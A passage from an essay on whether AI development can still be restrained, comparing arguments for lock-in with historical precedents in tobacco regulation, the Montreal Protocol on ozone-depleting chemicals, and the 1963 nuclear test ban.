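*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), by MIRI's Peter Barnett (not the Barnett at Mechanize), is the most systematic study of how governments could lose that ability. It grades a list of possible developments by how hard each would be to reverse. The table matches the usual arguments for lock-in with the nearest items on that list.

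| Argument | Kind of lock-in | Nearest item in Barnett | His grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry between the US and China | Political | States refuse international verification | Reversible |
| Scale of investment | Political | AI companies gain influence | Reversible |
| Dependence of users and governments | Political | Society comes to depend on AI | Difficult |
| Published model weights | Physical | Release of a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |
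| AI that speeds its own development | Political at first, then physical | Continued algorithmic progress | Almost impossible |

A country that slows down alone may fall behind, so each rival wants proof that the other is slowing too. That proof might require inspections of military data centres and secret research programmes. President Trump has rejected a slowdown, and neither the United States nor China is likely to accept such inspections today. Peter Barnett replies that the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to intrusive checks on their nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deep distrust. He grants that a war between the United States and China would make even basic talks unworkable.

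Investors have paid for data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving, and they imagine enormous returns. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that AI able to match human abilities would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, calculates that this is 222 times the value of the entire US stock market, and notes that Russell did not explain the figure at the hearing. Even a thousandth of that sum would be a powerful motive. But Russell had also signed the 2023 open letter that asked companies to pause the training of their largest models for six months, so he evidently thought people could resist the incentive.

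Dependence fits Arthur's model best. Each office, army or household that reorganises its work around AI finds it harder to do without, and gives others a reason to follow. This is a strong argument against switching AI off, but a weaker one against halting the development of new models. Peter Barnett's plan would forbid training above a set amount of computing power but let people keep using existing systems, much as American utilities kept running the reactors they had. Investors who had bet on better models would still lose money, and users would lose improvements they expected, but nobody would have to give up a tool they already relied on.

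Published weights are the clearest case of physical lock-in. A company may need 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips to train a leading model, but anyone with a few can run it once the weights are public. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Keeping a model private only partly solves the problem, because a developer that deletes it cannot prove to a foreign government that no copy survives.

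However, this lock-in applies to particular models and not to AI development as a whole, since releasing a model does not commit anyone to training its successor. Peter Barnett judges that existing systems could neither cause a catastrophe nor substantially help to build something that could. If he is right, the copies in circulation do not defeat his plan, but they would if one of them turned out to be good enough at AI research.

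The most serious argument is that AI could speed up its own development, which could leave governments physically unable to stop it even if they had the political will. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. Peter Barnett cites estimates that the computing power required falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, 100 chips would be enough in a little over six years at the slow rate, or in about 20 months at the fast rate. Inspectors can find a site with 100,000 chips, but they would struggle to find every group of 100.

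Governments could try to slow these savings by restricting research, which is possible while fairly few people can do the most advanced work. Once AI systems can do it too, monitoring human researchers will achieve little. New methods are also hard to suppress once published. Peter Barnett concludes that the window for restraint is closing but still open, and admits that nobody knows how to recognise the point of no return in advance. The twentyfold gap between the lowest and highest estimates is evidence of that uncertainty, which is a reason to act early but not a reason to believe that the point has already passed.

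### The answer to historical precedents

People who believe AI development is locked in argue that past reversals involved either products that had substitutes or weapons that only a few states could build. They say no country has given up a technology that its leaders expected to make it both richer and militarily stronger in general.

Two of Mechanize's founders, Erdil and Besiroglu, had made the point more carefully in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They observed that there is little precedent for regulating technologies that could raise economic output tenfold, because few if any have existed. They also found no compelling evidence that regulation could have substantially reduced, rather than delayed, the growth from technologies behind earlier leaps in production.

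This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats tobacco or nuclear testing as proof that governments can stop AI. But it doesn't show that they can't, because if governments have no record of trying to restrain something this valuable, they have no record of failing either. In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu concluded only that the feasibility of such regulation was uncertain, and that there was no good reason to be confident it could hold AI back for several decades. The claim of inevitability two years later goes well beyond that. And a delay too short to affect economic growth over decades might still be long enough for people who want time to make AI safer.

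The answer also relies on what leaders expect. A government that came to believe the next generation of AI would probably destroy it would no longer think that holding back meant giving up an advantage. As in Grace's model, it might still build that AI if it expected its rival to, so both would have to hold back, which the technology's usefulness does not rule out.

### Inevitability as a political tool

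The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of large technology companies, argues that nothing about AI's present course is inevitable and that the companies benefit when people think it is. Amba Kak, who helps run the institute, wrote with colleagues in 2023 that nearly every AI start-up depends on the computing infrastructure of Microsoft, Amazon and Google. On this view, a few firms' decisions set AI's course, and a government could make them decide differently.

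Leach looked for such talk in the six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, testified that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush without rules. Leach argues that this belief made legislators' work easier, since nobody has to design a law against something unstoppable. She also notes a tension between the industry witnesses' claim that AI is inevitable and their warning that anything but light regulation could stall it.

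The hearings do not show that senators got the idea from companies. Booker mentioned the genie in the first hearing and Dally in the third, so Booker did not get it from Dally's testimony. A claim can also be true even if it serves somebody's interests. Dally had a point that people can send AI software anywhere in the world at the press of a button.

The reply is stronger against political lock-in than against physical lock-in, because only political lock-in can arise partly from people believing in it. Arthur notes that expectations about what others will choose can worsen lock-in. A bill to pause AI development, like any other bill, can fail simply because legislators expect it to.

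Other critics accept that technology has some momentum but deny that it determines everything. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago (2025) answers the Mechanize essay by arguing that people can choose which technologies to develop sooner than others. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, admits that humanity coordinates poorly now but objects that the Mechanize essay leaves out the possibility that coordination could improve. A determinist can fairly ask for an example of such an improvement.

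### What the historical cases must show

History can supply examples only against political lock-in. To count against the arguments from investment and rivalry, the cases need to show three things:

1. A rich industry can lose. The industry must have been profitable and fighting the restriction when governments imposed it, and its business must have shrunk as a result. A case is weaker if the companies had already found something better to sell.
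2. Competing states can agree. Countries whose companies sell to the same customers must have accepted binding limits and kept to them, even though any one of them could have gained by staying out.
3. Military rivals can stop. Each side must have given up an activity that its own armed forces valued, while distrusting the other and having some way to catch it cheating.

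## Tobacco and whether a rich industry can lose

In the early 1960s about 40 percent of American adults smoked, including more than half of men. People smoked in hospitals, on aeroplanes and at medical conferences. Consumption rose from 54 cigarettes per adult in 1900 to a peak of 4,345 in 1963, according to the medical journal AJMC.

The industry also had a policy monopoly. *Smoking, Public Policy, and Public Opinion* describes an "iron triangle" of Congress, the Agriculture Department, and the tobacco farmers and cigarette companies. Legislators from tobacco-growing states sat on or chaired important committees. Tobacco farmers received price supports from the New Deal onwards and draft exemptions during the Second World War. The government later included cigarettes in foreign aid.

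Cigarettes had already survived one wave of prohibition. In the first two decades of the century, 15 states banned their sale, manufacture, possession or use, mostly on moral grounds. All 15 had repealed their bans by 1927.

### From the cancer studies to the advertising ban

*The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014), by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), recounts at length what followed. By the early 1950s, studies in several countries had found that people with lung cancer were far more likely to smoke than similar people without it. In 1954 the American Cancer Society announced that, among 180,000 older men, heavy smokers were dying of lung cancer at 5 to 16 times the rate of non-smokers.

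The heads of the main cigarette companies met in December 1953 to agree on a response. They set up a research committee, and its first scientific head publicly questioned the evidence. For decades the companies paid for research meant to draw attention away from cigarettes. In a 1954 Gallup poll, 83 percent of Americans had heard that smoking might cause lung cancer, but only 41 percent believed it. Consumption dipped in 1953 and 1954 and then rose again.

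In 1962 the Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, began to assemble a committee of ten scientists who had never taken a public position on smoking. He let the tobacco industry reject candidates, which made the committee's verdict hard to dismiss. In January 1964 the committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. But in a 1966 Harris poll, only 40 percent of Americans called smoking a major cause of the disease.

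Congress responded in 1965 with a law that helped the industry. The law required packets to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health", a much weaker statement than the committee's finding. In return, it barred the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from taking any new action against cigarette advertising for four years.

The Federal Communications Commission's Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to air both sides of a controversial issue. In 1967 a lawyer named John Banzhaf persuaded the commission to apply it to cigarette commercials. The networks had to give free time to anti-smoking messages, and they broadcast 1,300 of them in 1968. Annual consumption per adult fell from 4,197 cigarettes in 1966 to 3,969 in 1970.

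Congress then banned cigarette commercials on television and radio from January 1971. The ban may at first have helped the industry sell cigarettes, though it looked like a severe defeat. With no commercials to answer, broadcasters no longer had to run the free messages, and consumption rose for a time. The companies moved their money to magazines, billboards and promotions. The FTC's *Cigarette Report for 2022* (2023) shows that their marketing budget grew from $361 million in 1970 to $1.5 billion in 1981.

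### How the policy monopoly broke

As long as people thought of smoking as a private choice, most politicians saw little for the government to do beyond informing smokers. That began to change when non-smokers campaigned against second-hand smoke in the early 1970s, though there was still little evidence that it harmed them. Arizona restricted smoking in some public places in 1973, and in 1977 Berkeley became the first city to limit it in restaurants. Studies from Japan, Greece and the United States linked second-hand smoke to disease in 1980 and 1981, and the Surgeon General confirmed in 1986 that it causes lung cancer. Between 1985 and 1988 the number of communities with laws against smoking in public almost quadrupled, to more than 300.

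Cities were a good place to pass anti-smoking laws because the industry's allies were mostly in Congress and the state capitals. *Bottom-Up Federalism*, which examined three types of anti-smoking law, found that these laws spread from cities to states, though this depended on the professionalism of the state legislature and the strength of the state's health advocates. State legislatures could forbid cities to go further than state law, and several did. *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions* records that no state had a comprehensive smoke-free law at the end of 2001. By 2013, the CDC counted 24 states that banned smoking in workplaces, restaurants and bars.

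The courts were slower to turn against the companies. Smokers had sued for decades and almost always lost, because juries thought smokers had accepted the risk. In 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued on behalf of the state to recover what it had spent treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Derthick (2001), in *Federalism and the Politics of Tobacco*, reports that Moore's side commissioned a poll in four counties and learned that a jury would probably still favour the companies. They therefore filed in a court where a judge would decide the case without a jury.

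The companies were also losing credibility. In 1994 seven chief executives swore before Congress that they believed nicotine was not addictive. An employee of an industry law firm released internal papers that exposed the companies' misconduct, and the lawsuits later uncovered tens of millions more pages. The documents showed that the companies had long known nicotine was addictive.

By the end of May 1997, 31 states had followed Mississippi in suing the tobacco companies. Four states soon settled separately, and the companies raised cigarette prices across the country to pay them. Smokers everywhere were now funding payments to those four states, so every other attorney general had a reason to claim a share. In spring 1998, Congress considered a national settlement but failed to pass one. That November, the remaining 46 states signed a joint settlement. Six of them, including Virginia, Kentucky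 and North Carolina, had never sued. The companies agreed to pay $206 billion over 25 years and to stop advertising on billboards.

It is a good example of positive feedback, but it didn't depend on widespread public anger. Derthick points out that many of the attorneys general had weak cases and that judges had already thrown some out. The attorneys general settled partly because they might have lost.

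Congress finally gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco in 2009. The law forbids the agency to ban cigarettes altogether, and Philip Morris, the largest company, supported it.

Other governments had meanwhile agreed on a treaty, the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, in May 2003. More than 180 parties have joined, but the United States signed it and never ratified it. The treaty is unusual in directly targeting the industry's political influence. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their health policies from the industry's interests. *Who calls the shots in tobacco control policy?*, a comparison of six European countries, treats a government's interpretation of that article as one factor that can keep a policy monopoly in place.

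### How fast smoking fell

The share of American adults who smoke was 42.4 percent in 1965, 28.8 percent in 1987 and 24.1 percent in 1998, according to the Washington Examiner's *Glance* (2014). *Early Release of Selected Estimates* (Norris, Bottoms-McClain and Adjaye-Gbewonyo, 2026) reports the latest official figure, 9.1 percent for 2025. The share fell by an average of slightly more than half a percentage point a year over those 60 years, at a similar pace before and after the 1998 settlement.

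The decline sped up, however, in proportion to the smokers who remained. The smoking rate shrank by about 1.7 percent a year before 1998 and by about 3.5 percent a year afterwards. These figures support Derthick's argument that policy between 1964 and 1994 was "not ineffective", but they are also consistent with the later measures having made a difference.

Total sales took longer to start falling because the population was growing. They rose from 516.5 billion cigarettes in 1963 to a record 636.5 billion in 1981, then fell to 173.5 billion in 2022. The yearly changes in the FTC figures give some idea of which steps mattered.

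| Year | What happened | Change in cigarettes sold |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Surgeon General's report | −2.2% |
| 1966 | First warning labels | +1.7% |
| 1971 | Ban on broadcast advertising | +2.4% |
| 1983 | Federal cigarette tax doubles | −4.6% |
| 1986 | Surgeon General's report on second-hand smoke | −2.2% |
| 1999 | First full year of the 46-state settlement | −10.3% |
| 2009 | Federal tax rises by 62 cents a packet; FDA law | −9.9% |

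The large falls came when cigarettes became more expensive. The tax probably explains most of the drop in 2009, since it took effect in April and Congress did not pass the FDA law until June. Labels and the advertising ban had no visible effect in the years they began.

Single years can mislead, though, because these figures count sales to wholesalers and retailers, who build up stocks and run them down. Sales fell by 8.9 percent in 1993 without any comparable policy step, and most of that fall reversed the next year. The Agriculture Department's estimate of how much people smoked fell by only about 6.5 percent in 1999.

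The lawsuits may also have weakened the industry politically. *Litigation and the Political Clout of the Tobacco Companies* used state beer taxes as a comparison and found that cigarette taxes were about 10 cents higher after the settlement than they would otherwise have been.

The effect of smoking bans is harder to see. *Strengthening tobacco control research* cites an analysis of 21 jurisdictions, 13 of which showed no change in the smoking trend after a smoke-free law. Such laws may still have made smoking less acceptable over many years, which a before-and-after comparison would miss.

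So a rich industry did lose, though only partly. Americans bought 73 percent fewer cigarettes in 2022 than in 1981, and most of the fall in smoking came before the companies had e-cigarettes to sell. But the companies have stayed profitable by charging the remaining smokers more, and in 2022 they still spent $8 billion on marketing, mostly on discounts.

The change was also slow. Local smoking bans, state lawsuits and statewide smoke-free laws each spread in a burst, but smoking declined gradually over six decades, and cigarettes are still legal. On the four-level scale, the tobacco case reached the third level in 1965 with a weak rule, and real progress on the fourth took a generation or more. The case strongly supports the weak claim about stability, because record sales seventeen years after the Surgeon General's report would have persuaded many observers that the industry was untouchable.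 It gives much less support to the expectation that an established industry will end abruptly.

### Generational bans

A generational ban makes it illegal ever to sell tobacco to people born after a certain date, so the legal market shrinks as existing smokers age and die. New Zealand passed one in December 2022 that covered anyone born in 2009 or later. The Labour government that introduced it lost the next election, and a new coalition repealed the law in February 2024, almost three years before the ban was to begin. The coalition's finance minister had said that the tobacco revenue would help pay for tax cuts.

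The United Kingdom chose the same birth date, 1 January 2009, and has got further. A Conservative government announced the policy in October 2023 and lost power before it could pass the bill, but Labour took it up. The act received royal assent on 29 April 2026 (UK government, *Tobacco and Vapes Bill becomes law*, 2026). Nixon (2026), who runs the cigarette company Philip Morris International in Britain, counts almost a thousand days from announcement to law in *The crucial next stage of the Tobacco and Vapes Act*. The sales ban begins on 1 January 2027, as confirmed by the campaigning charity Action on Smoking and Health (ASH) in *New year, new smokefree future* (1 December).

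Support from both main parties makes the British ban safer from repeal than New Zealand's was, but nobody has yet seen it work. A generational ban is easy to pass because it takes nothing from people who already smoke, but in its early years it is also easy to repeal, because the people it protects haven't noticed any benefit. Rules against smoking in restaurants have lasted better, probably because non-smokers benefit every time they eat out.

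### What carries over to AI

Industry-funded doubt could slow restrictions on AI as it slowed those on tobacco, though AI companies are in an odd position to spread it. Cigarette makers denied for decades that their product was deadly, while Amodei and other heads of AI companies warn publicly that theirs could be catastrophic. In a 1960s survey, well over half of smokers thought most people would not believe smoking was dangerous until the industry admitted it. AI leaders have admitted that their product could be dangerous, and development continues. Doubt is more likely to matter in arguments over particular rules. Industry money can also reduce coverage of a subject without anyone disputing the facts. One study that the CDC cites found that magazines with an average amount of cigarette advertising were 38 percent less likely to cover the dangers of smoking than magazines with none.

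Critics of AI can also change venue, and states have already begun to sue AI companies. The tobacco settlement shows that a few early successes can bring in dozens of reluctant states. But it also gave the states a financial stake in the industry's survival, and Derthick notes that its terms protected the existing companies from new competitors. A similar settlement over AI might pay for some harms without slowing development.

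Moore could sue because Mississippi had hospital bills for identifiable people. Some harms from AI, such as a chatbot's part in a suicide, also have identifiable victims, but a catastrophe that hasn't happened has no plaintiffs and no death rate to study. The argument about bystanders applies better to AI, since people who never use it would share the risk.

Progress against tobacco was slow partly because cigarettes are addictive and tens of millions of people had to quit or never start. Halting the training of the largest AI models would require only a few companies to stop, so it could happen much faster. But a few companies also made nearly all American cigarettes, and the federal government never ordered them to stop.

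Tobacco is least useful as a precedent for AI on the question of rivalry. Berkeley's diners got cleaner air regardless of what neighboring cities did, and no foreign power gained an advantage when Americans smoked less. Each city or state could therefore act alone, which is how the campaign got around Congress. But a city that banned training AI models would still face the risks from models trained elsewhere.

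## Ozone-depleting chemicals and whether competing states can agree

The ozone layer, unlike the air in a Berkeley restaurant, is shared by every country. It shields the ground from ultraviolet light, and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) released in any one country thin it over all the others. In the 1970s, companies in the United States, Europe and Japan earned billions of dollars from CFCs, which cooled refrigerators and air conditioners and propelled sprays from cans. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve the use of CFCs, and by 1996 the rich countries had almost entirely stopped making them.

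### From spray cans to a full phase-out

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms that destroy ozone. The reaction doesn't use up the chlorine, so each atom goes on to destroy more ozone. Scientists had linked ozone loss to skin cancer three years earlier, and one estimate was 7,000 extra cases a year for every 1 percent of ozone lost.

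Americans, who used almost half the world's CFCs, responded quickly to the theory that these chemicals deplete ozone, though it was still unproven. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that they cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, told a Senate panel that the theory was "purely speculative". The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) nevertheless banned CFCs from all but essential sprays in 1978, and American production of CFC sprays fell by nearly 95 percent. The ban cost little because people could use pumps and roll-on sticks instead.

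Then progress stopped. Most European governments refused to follow. Britain was the most resistant, because its CFC exports earned foreign currency and the producer Imperial Chemical Industries had influence with the government. Europe overtook the United States as the main source of emissions. The Reagan administration was sceptical too, and in 1982 American delegates to international talks said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they knew by then. That year, the effort to restrict CFCs appeared to have failed.

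In 1983, under a new head of the EPA, the United States began asking other countries to copy its aerosol ban, which would cost American companies almost nothing, but Europe still refused. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its members to research and monitoring, and IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* notes that many people were disappointed that it contained no controls. But at the last moment the United States and its allies added a separate resolution, which Central College's *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019) calls the springboard for the Montreal Protocol. The resolution let the UN Environment Programme reopen talks to seek a binding agreement by 1987. European industry opposed the resolution, but Denmark, West Germany and the Netherlands helped get it passed.

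Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 percent since 1957, the loss known as the "ozone hole". Formal negotiations began in December 1986. The Americans proposed a 95 percent cut in CFCs and the Europeans proposed a freeze. In September 1987, thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's paper, they settled on a 50 percent cut by 1998, with a freeze from 1992 on the three main halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later recalled that even during the talks few observers thought governments could agree on strong controls.

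On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts in CFCs. On 15 March a scientific panel set up by NASA concluded that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole and that ozone was also declining elsewhere. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments agreed in London in 1990 to end production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries forward to the start of 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010.

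### Results so far

World consumption of CFCs, which is nearly the same as production, fell from about 1.1 million tonnes in 1986 to about 110,000 in 2001, weighted by how strongly each chemical depletes ozone. In November 2026, the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, said that 99.5 percent of all ozone-depleting substances had been phased out. This is a clear case of the fourth level on the four-level scale, and a much faster one than tobacco.

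The ozone layer is recovering slowly because some CFCs last a century or more. The UN's 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. NOAA and its partners are due to release the full 2026 assessment at the end of the year. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes new research suggesting that space debris and leaks of chemicals that factories use as raw materials could delay recovery by up to a decade.

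A single year's ozone hole is a poor guide to the trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). But the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in area since 1979, according to the Ozone Secretariat, mainly because polar winds were unusually strong.

Governments have mostly kept their promises, and scientists can catch those who don't by sampling the air. Around 2013, emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, began to rise. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after they published their findings. However, at their meeting in November 2026, governments were still discussing why the air contains more HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, than countries report emitting.

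### Why acting alone was worthwhile

A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and by 1986 the American ones were making progress on substitutes. That year DuPont publicly supported an international freeze. Sunstein thinks it probably cared about its reputation, made little profit from CFCs, and expected to beat foreign rivals in the market for replacements. European officials suspected that American producers had secretly developed substitutes. Falkner (2005) argues more generally that businesses in favour of regulation are key to effective environmental agreements.

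So Montreal is weak evidence that governments can defeat a rich industry, since the largest company had something else to sell. It is better evidence on whether competing states can agree, although here too the United States had an unusually easy decision. Sunstein reproduces the EPA's estimates from the time, in 1985 dollars:

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
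| Ozone lost by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone lost by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |
| Net benefit to the United States | none | $1,352 billion | $3,554 billion |

The cost was $21 billion in either case. Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer, which the EPA expected to kill more than five million Americans by 2165 if nobody acted. The President's Council of Economic Advisers reached a similar conclusion, and documents in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) show that this finding helped sway a divided cabinet.

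These figures are debatable, especially over so long a period, and the EPA may have wanted the treaty to look good. Still, they are why Sunstein denies that the United States faced a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does. On the EPA's figures, the country would have gained by cutting its emissions even if nobody else had. But this would only have delayed the damage. By 2100 the ozone layer would have been almost as thin as with no controls, so lasting protection required an agreement.

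### How a trade ban changes the choice

Other countries had less to gain and more reason to let someone else pay. The Protocol dealt with this by banning trade between members and non-members in the chemicals and in products that used them. As more countries joined, the market left to outsiders shrank until they had little choice but to join too. The economist Scott Barrett has studied how such a ban works, and Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* summarises this effect.

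Suppose there are ten identical countries. Giving up CFCs costs a country 3 units and brings every country, itself included, 1 unit of benefit. Trade with each of the other nine is worth 1 unit. The table shows how one country's total payoff depends on how many of the others have joined.

| Others who have joined | Stay out, no trade ban | Join, no trade ban | Stay out, trade ban | Join, trade ban |
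|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7 | 9 | −2 |
| 5 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 8 |
| 6 | 15 | 13 | 9 | 10 |
| 9 | 18 | 16 | 9 | 16 |

Without the trade ban, staying out is always better by 2 units, so no country joins and each gets 9, although each would get 16 if all joined. With the ban, an outsider loses a trading partner whenever another country joins, which cancels the benefit it gets from that country's cuts. Once six other countries have joined, joining is the better choice, and no member then has a reason to leave.

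The ban does not help the first few members, who lose most of their trade. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude that linking trade to a shared benefit produces, at best, a coordination game. Everyone staying out remains a stable outcome, as racing does in Grace's model, so countries still need some way to move together. The Protocol took effect only after at least 11 states, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so no government was bound until enough others had joined.

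Poorer countries also wanted compensation. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people were responsible for over 90 percent of its CFCs. The Protocol let developing countries increase their use up to a limit for ten years before they had to cut it. In London in 1990, the members added a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes. China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has $695 million for 2027 to 2029. *Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theory analysis, argues that the ten-year delay made the agreement less stable and that developing countries could have bargained for more.

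### Did the ozone hole cause the treaty?

In the popular account, the hole frightened governments into acting. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* describes world leaders and scientists springing "into action" after the discovery, and IISD says that it spurred them on. Sunstein quotes a study of British policy by James Maxwell and Sanford Weiner, who judged that the discovery "dramatically transformed the politics of the international negotiations". Benedick, who took part in the negotiations, disagreed in his history of them. He maintained that the hole did not drive the talks, because scientists had not yet explained it and the negotiators relied on forecasts of gradual global ozone loss.

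The dates partly support Benedick. The United States had wanted international controls since 1983, and governments scheduled the negotiations two months before the *Nature* paper appeared. Scientists announced the aircraft measurements that tied the hole to chlorine two weeks after the signing. The economists' case in Washington also rested on skin cancer in the United States, which did not depend on the Antarctic hole.

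But Europe rejected binding cuts before the ozone hole was discovered and accepted a 50 percent cut two years after. Even if negotiators don't consider an alarming discovery themselves, they can still feel the pressure it puts on their governments. Benedick also had a natural reason to credit diplomacy. Most likely, the hole made an agreement easier to reach in talks that would have taken place anyway.

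The ozone hole influenced policy more after 1987, once scientists had shown that CFCs caused it. The Montreal Protocol's original 50 percent cut would have let chlorine in the stratosphere keep rising for decades. DuPont's announcement that it would stop making CFCs and the agreement to phase them out fully both came after the cause was established.

### Why Kyoto went differently

Sunstein compares Montreal with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement to cut greenhouse gases, which the United States refused to ratify. Influential American estimates at the time suggested that the United States would lose from Kyoto even if every member complied. Europe and the United States had also switched positions since Montreal, with Europe now pushing for action. Sunstein infers that governments act on what they see as their own costs and benefits, and that neither side was simply greener than the other.

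Barrett puts more weight on enforcement, arguing that Kyoto covered too many gases and industries together to be enforceable. The lawyer Daniel Magraw, replying to Sunstein in 2008, thought he played down the differences between ozone depletion and climate change. *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a post on the American legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, objects to his reliance on cost-benefit analysis because a country's total costs and benefits are a poor guide to what its politicians will do. Tobacco supports this objection, since cutting smoking would have saved a great many American lives, yet Congress protected the industry for decades. A favourable national estimate probably helped at Montreal because the main company had stopped resisting.

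### The same conditions for AI

The Montreal Protocol was manageable because only a few producers made ozone-depleting chemicals. Leading AI models and the chips they need also come from only a few producers. Members of an AI agreement could refuse to sell those chips to non-members, and could offer poorer countries money or access to existing AI systems in return for joining.

The Protocol's delayed deadlines would be risky to copy in an AI agreement. CFCs do harm in proportion to the total amount in the air, so ten extra years of use by countries that used little did limited damage. If a single advanced model could cause a catastrophe, one country with ten extra years could do all the harm the agreement was supposed to prevent.

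AI also lacks a substitute. A refrigerator works about as well with a different coolant, but buyers want the next AI model to be more capable, and a halt would prevent that. Developers could keep selling their existing models, though that is a much worse deal than DuPont's. Compliance would also be harder to check. Anyone with the right instruments can detect CFCs from outside the country that releases them, whereas a training run emits nothing comparable.

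It is less clear whether a trade ban would work for AI. In the example, ten equal countries face the same choice, and six members can pressure the other four. In AI, the United States and China matter far more than any other country, so pressure on the others would probably have little effect until those two agreed. A large country cut off from chips might give in or learn to make its own.

People disagree most about whether the United States would gain by slowing down alone. Someone who thinks the next generation of models could be disastrous may value even a short delay, much as the EPA valued unilateral cuts that would have made almost no difference by 2100, while someone who shares McGuire's wish for a long lead over China will see slowing down mostly as a loss. The EPA could start from a known link between ultraviolet light and skin cancer, but nobody has an equally accepted way to calculate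 the risk from AI.

Rivalry over CFCs was also purely commercial. Armies used halons to put out fires but did not expect them to decide a war, so no government had to worry that a rival who cheated on the Protocol would become a military threat.

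## Nuclear testing and whether military rivals can stop

In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union both expected nuclear weapons to decide any war between them and believed they had to keep testing new designs to improve their weapons. Each suspected the other would cheat on a promise to stop. Nevertheless, in August 1963 they agreed to end all tests except those underground. Of the famous precedents, this most closely resembles the rivalry between the United States and China over AI.

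### Fallout and the first halt

On 1 March 1954 American scientists exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. The explosion was equal to 15 million tons of TNT, more than twice what they had expected. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, about 85 miles away. The crew fell ill and one died. Within weeks Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing.

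Americans soon found fallout at home. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) recounts that radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955 and that strontium-90 began to appear in wheat and milk in 1959. Strontium behaves like calcium, so the body stores it in bones and teeth. From 1958, scientists and volunteers in St. Louis collected baby teeth and found that strontium-90 was building up in them. By then, the chemist Linus Pauling had helped draft an appeal against testing that 11,000 scientists signed, according to Common Dreams (2013).

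President Eisenhower resisted a test ban for more than three years. His Democratic opponent in 1956, Adlai Stevenson, campaigned for a halt to hydrogen bomb tests and lost in 41 states. Eisenhower accepted the idea in his second term, and from November 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing while they negotiated. No treaty required the halt and no inspectors verified it, but it covered every kind of test and lasted 34 months.

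The moratorium is good evidence that military rivals can stop, at least for a while. But the two sides had prepared for it by testing as fast as they could. In 1958 the United States carried out 77 tests and the Soviet Union 34, both more than in any earlier year.

### The Soviet resumption and the treaty

At the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would test again. It exploded 50 bombs in the atmosphere within 60 days, including the most powerful in history. The United States resumed underground testing in September and atmospheric testing the following spring. In 1962 the two countries carried out 175 tests, more than in any other year.

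In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Their leaders then tried again for a ban on all tests, but they could not agree on inspections. Instruments in other countries could detect an explosion in the atmosphere, but a small one underground could look like an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites. The historian Lawrence Wittner describes in *Looking Back* how the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, persuaded his colleagues to accept two or three visits a year in the belief that this would satisfy President Kennedy. When Kennedy asked for more, Khrushchev felt betrayed.

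The negotiators avoided the problem by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that this removed the need for the on-site inspections that worried the Soviet government, and that the final talks took only 12 days. Ministers signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963, and the US Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19.

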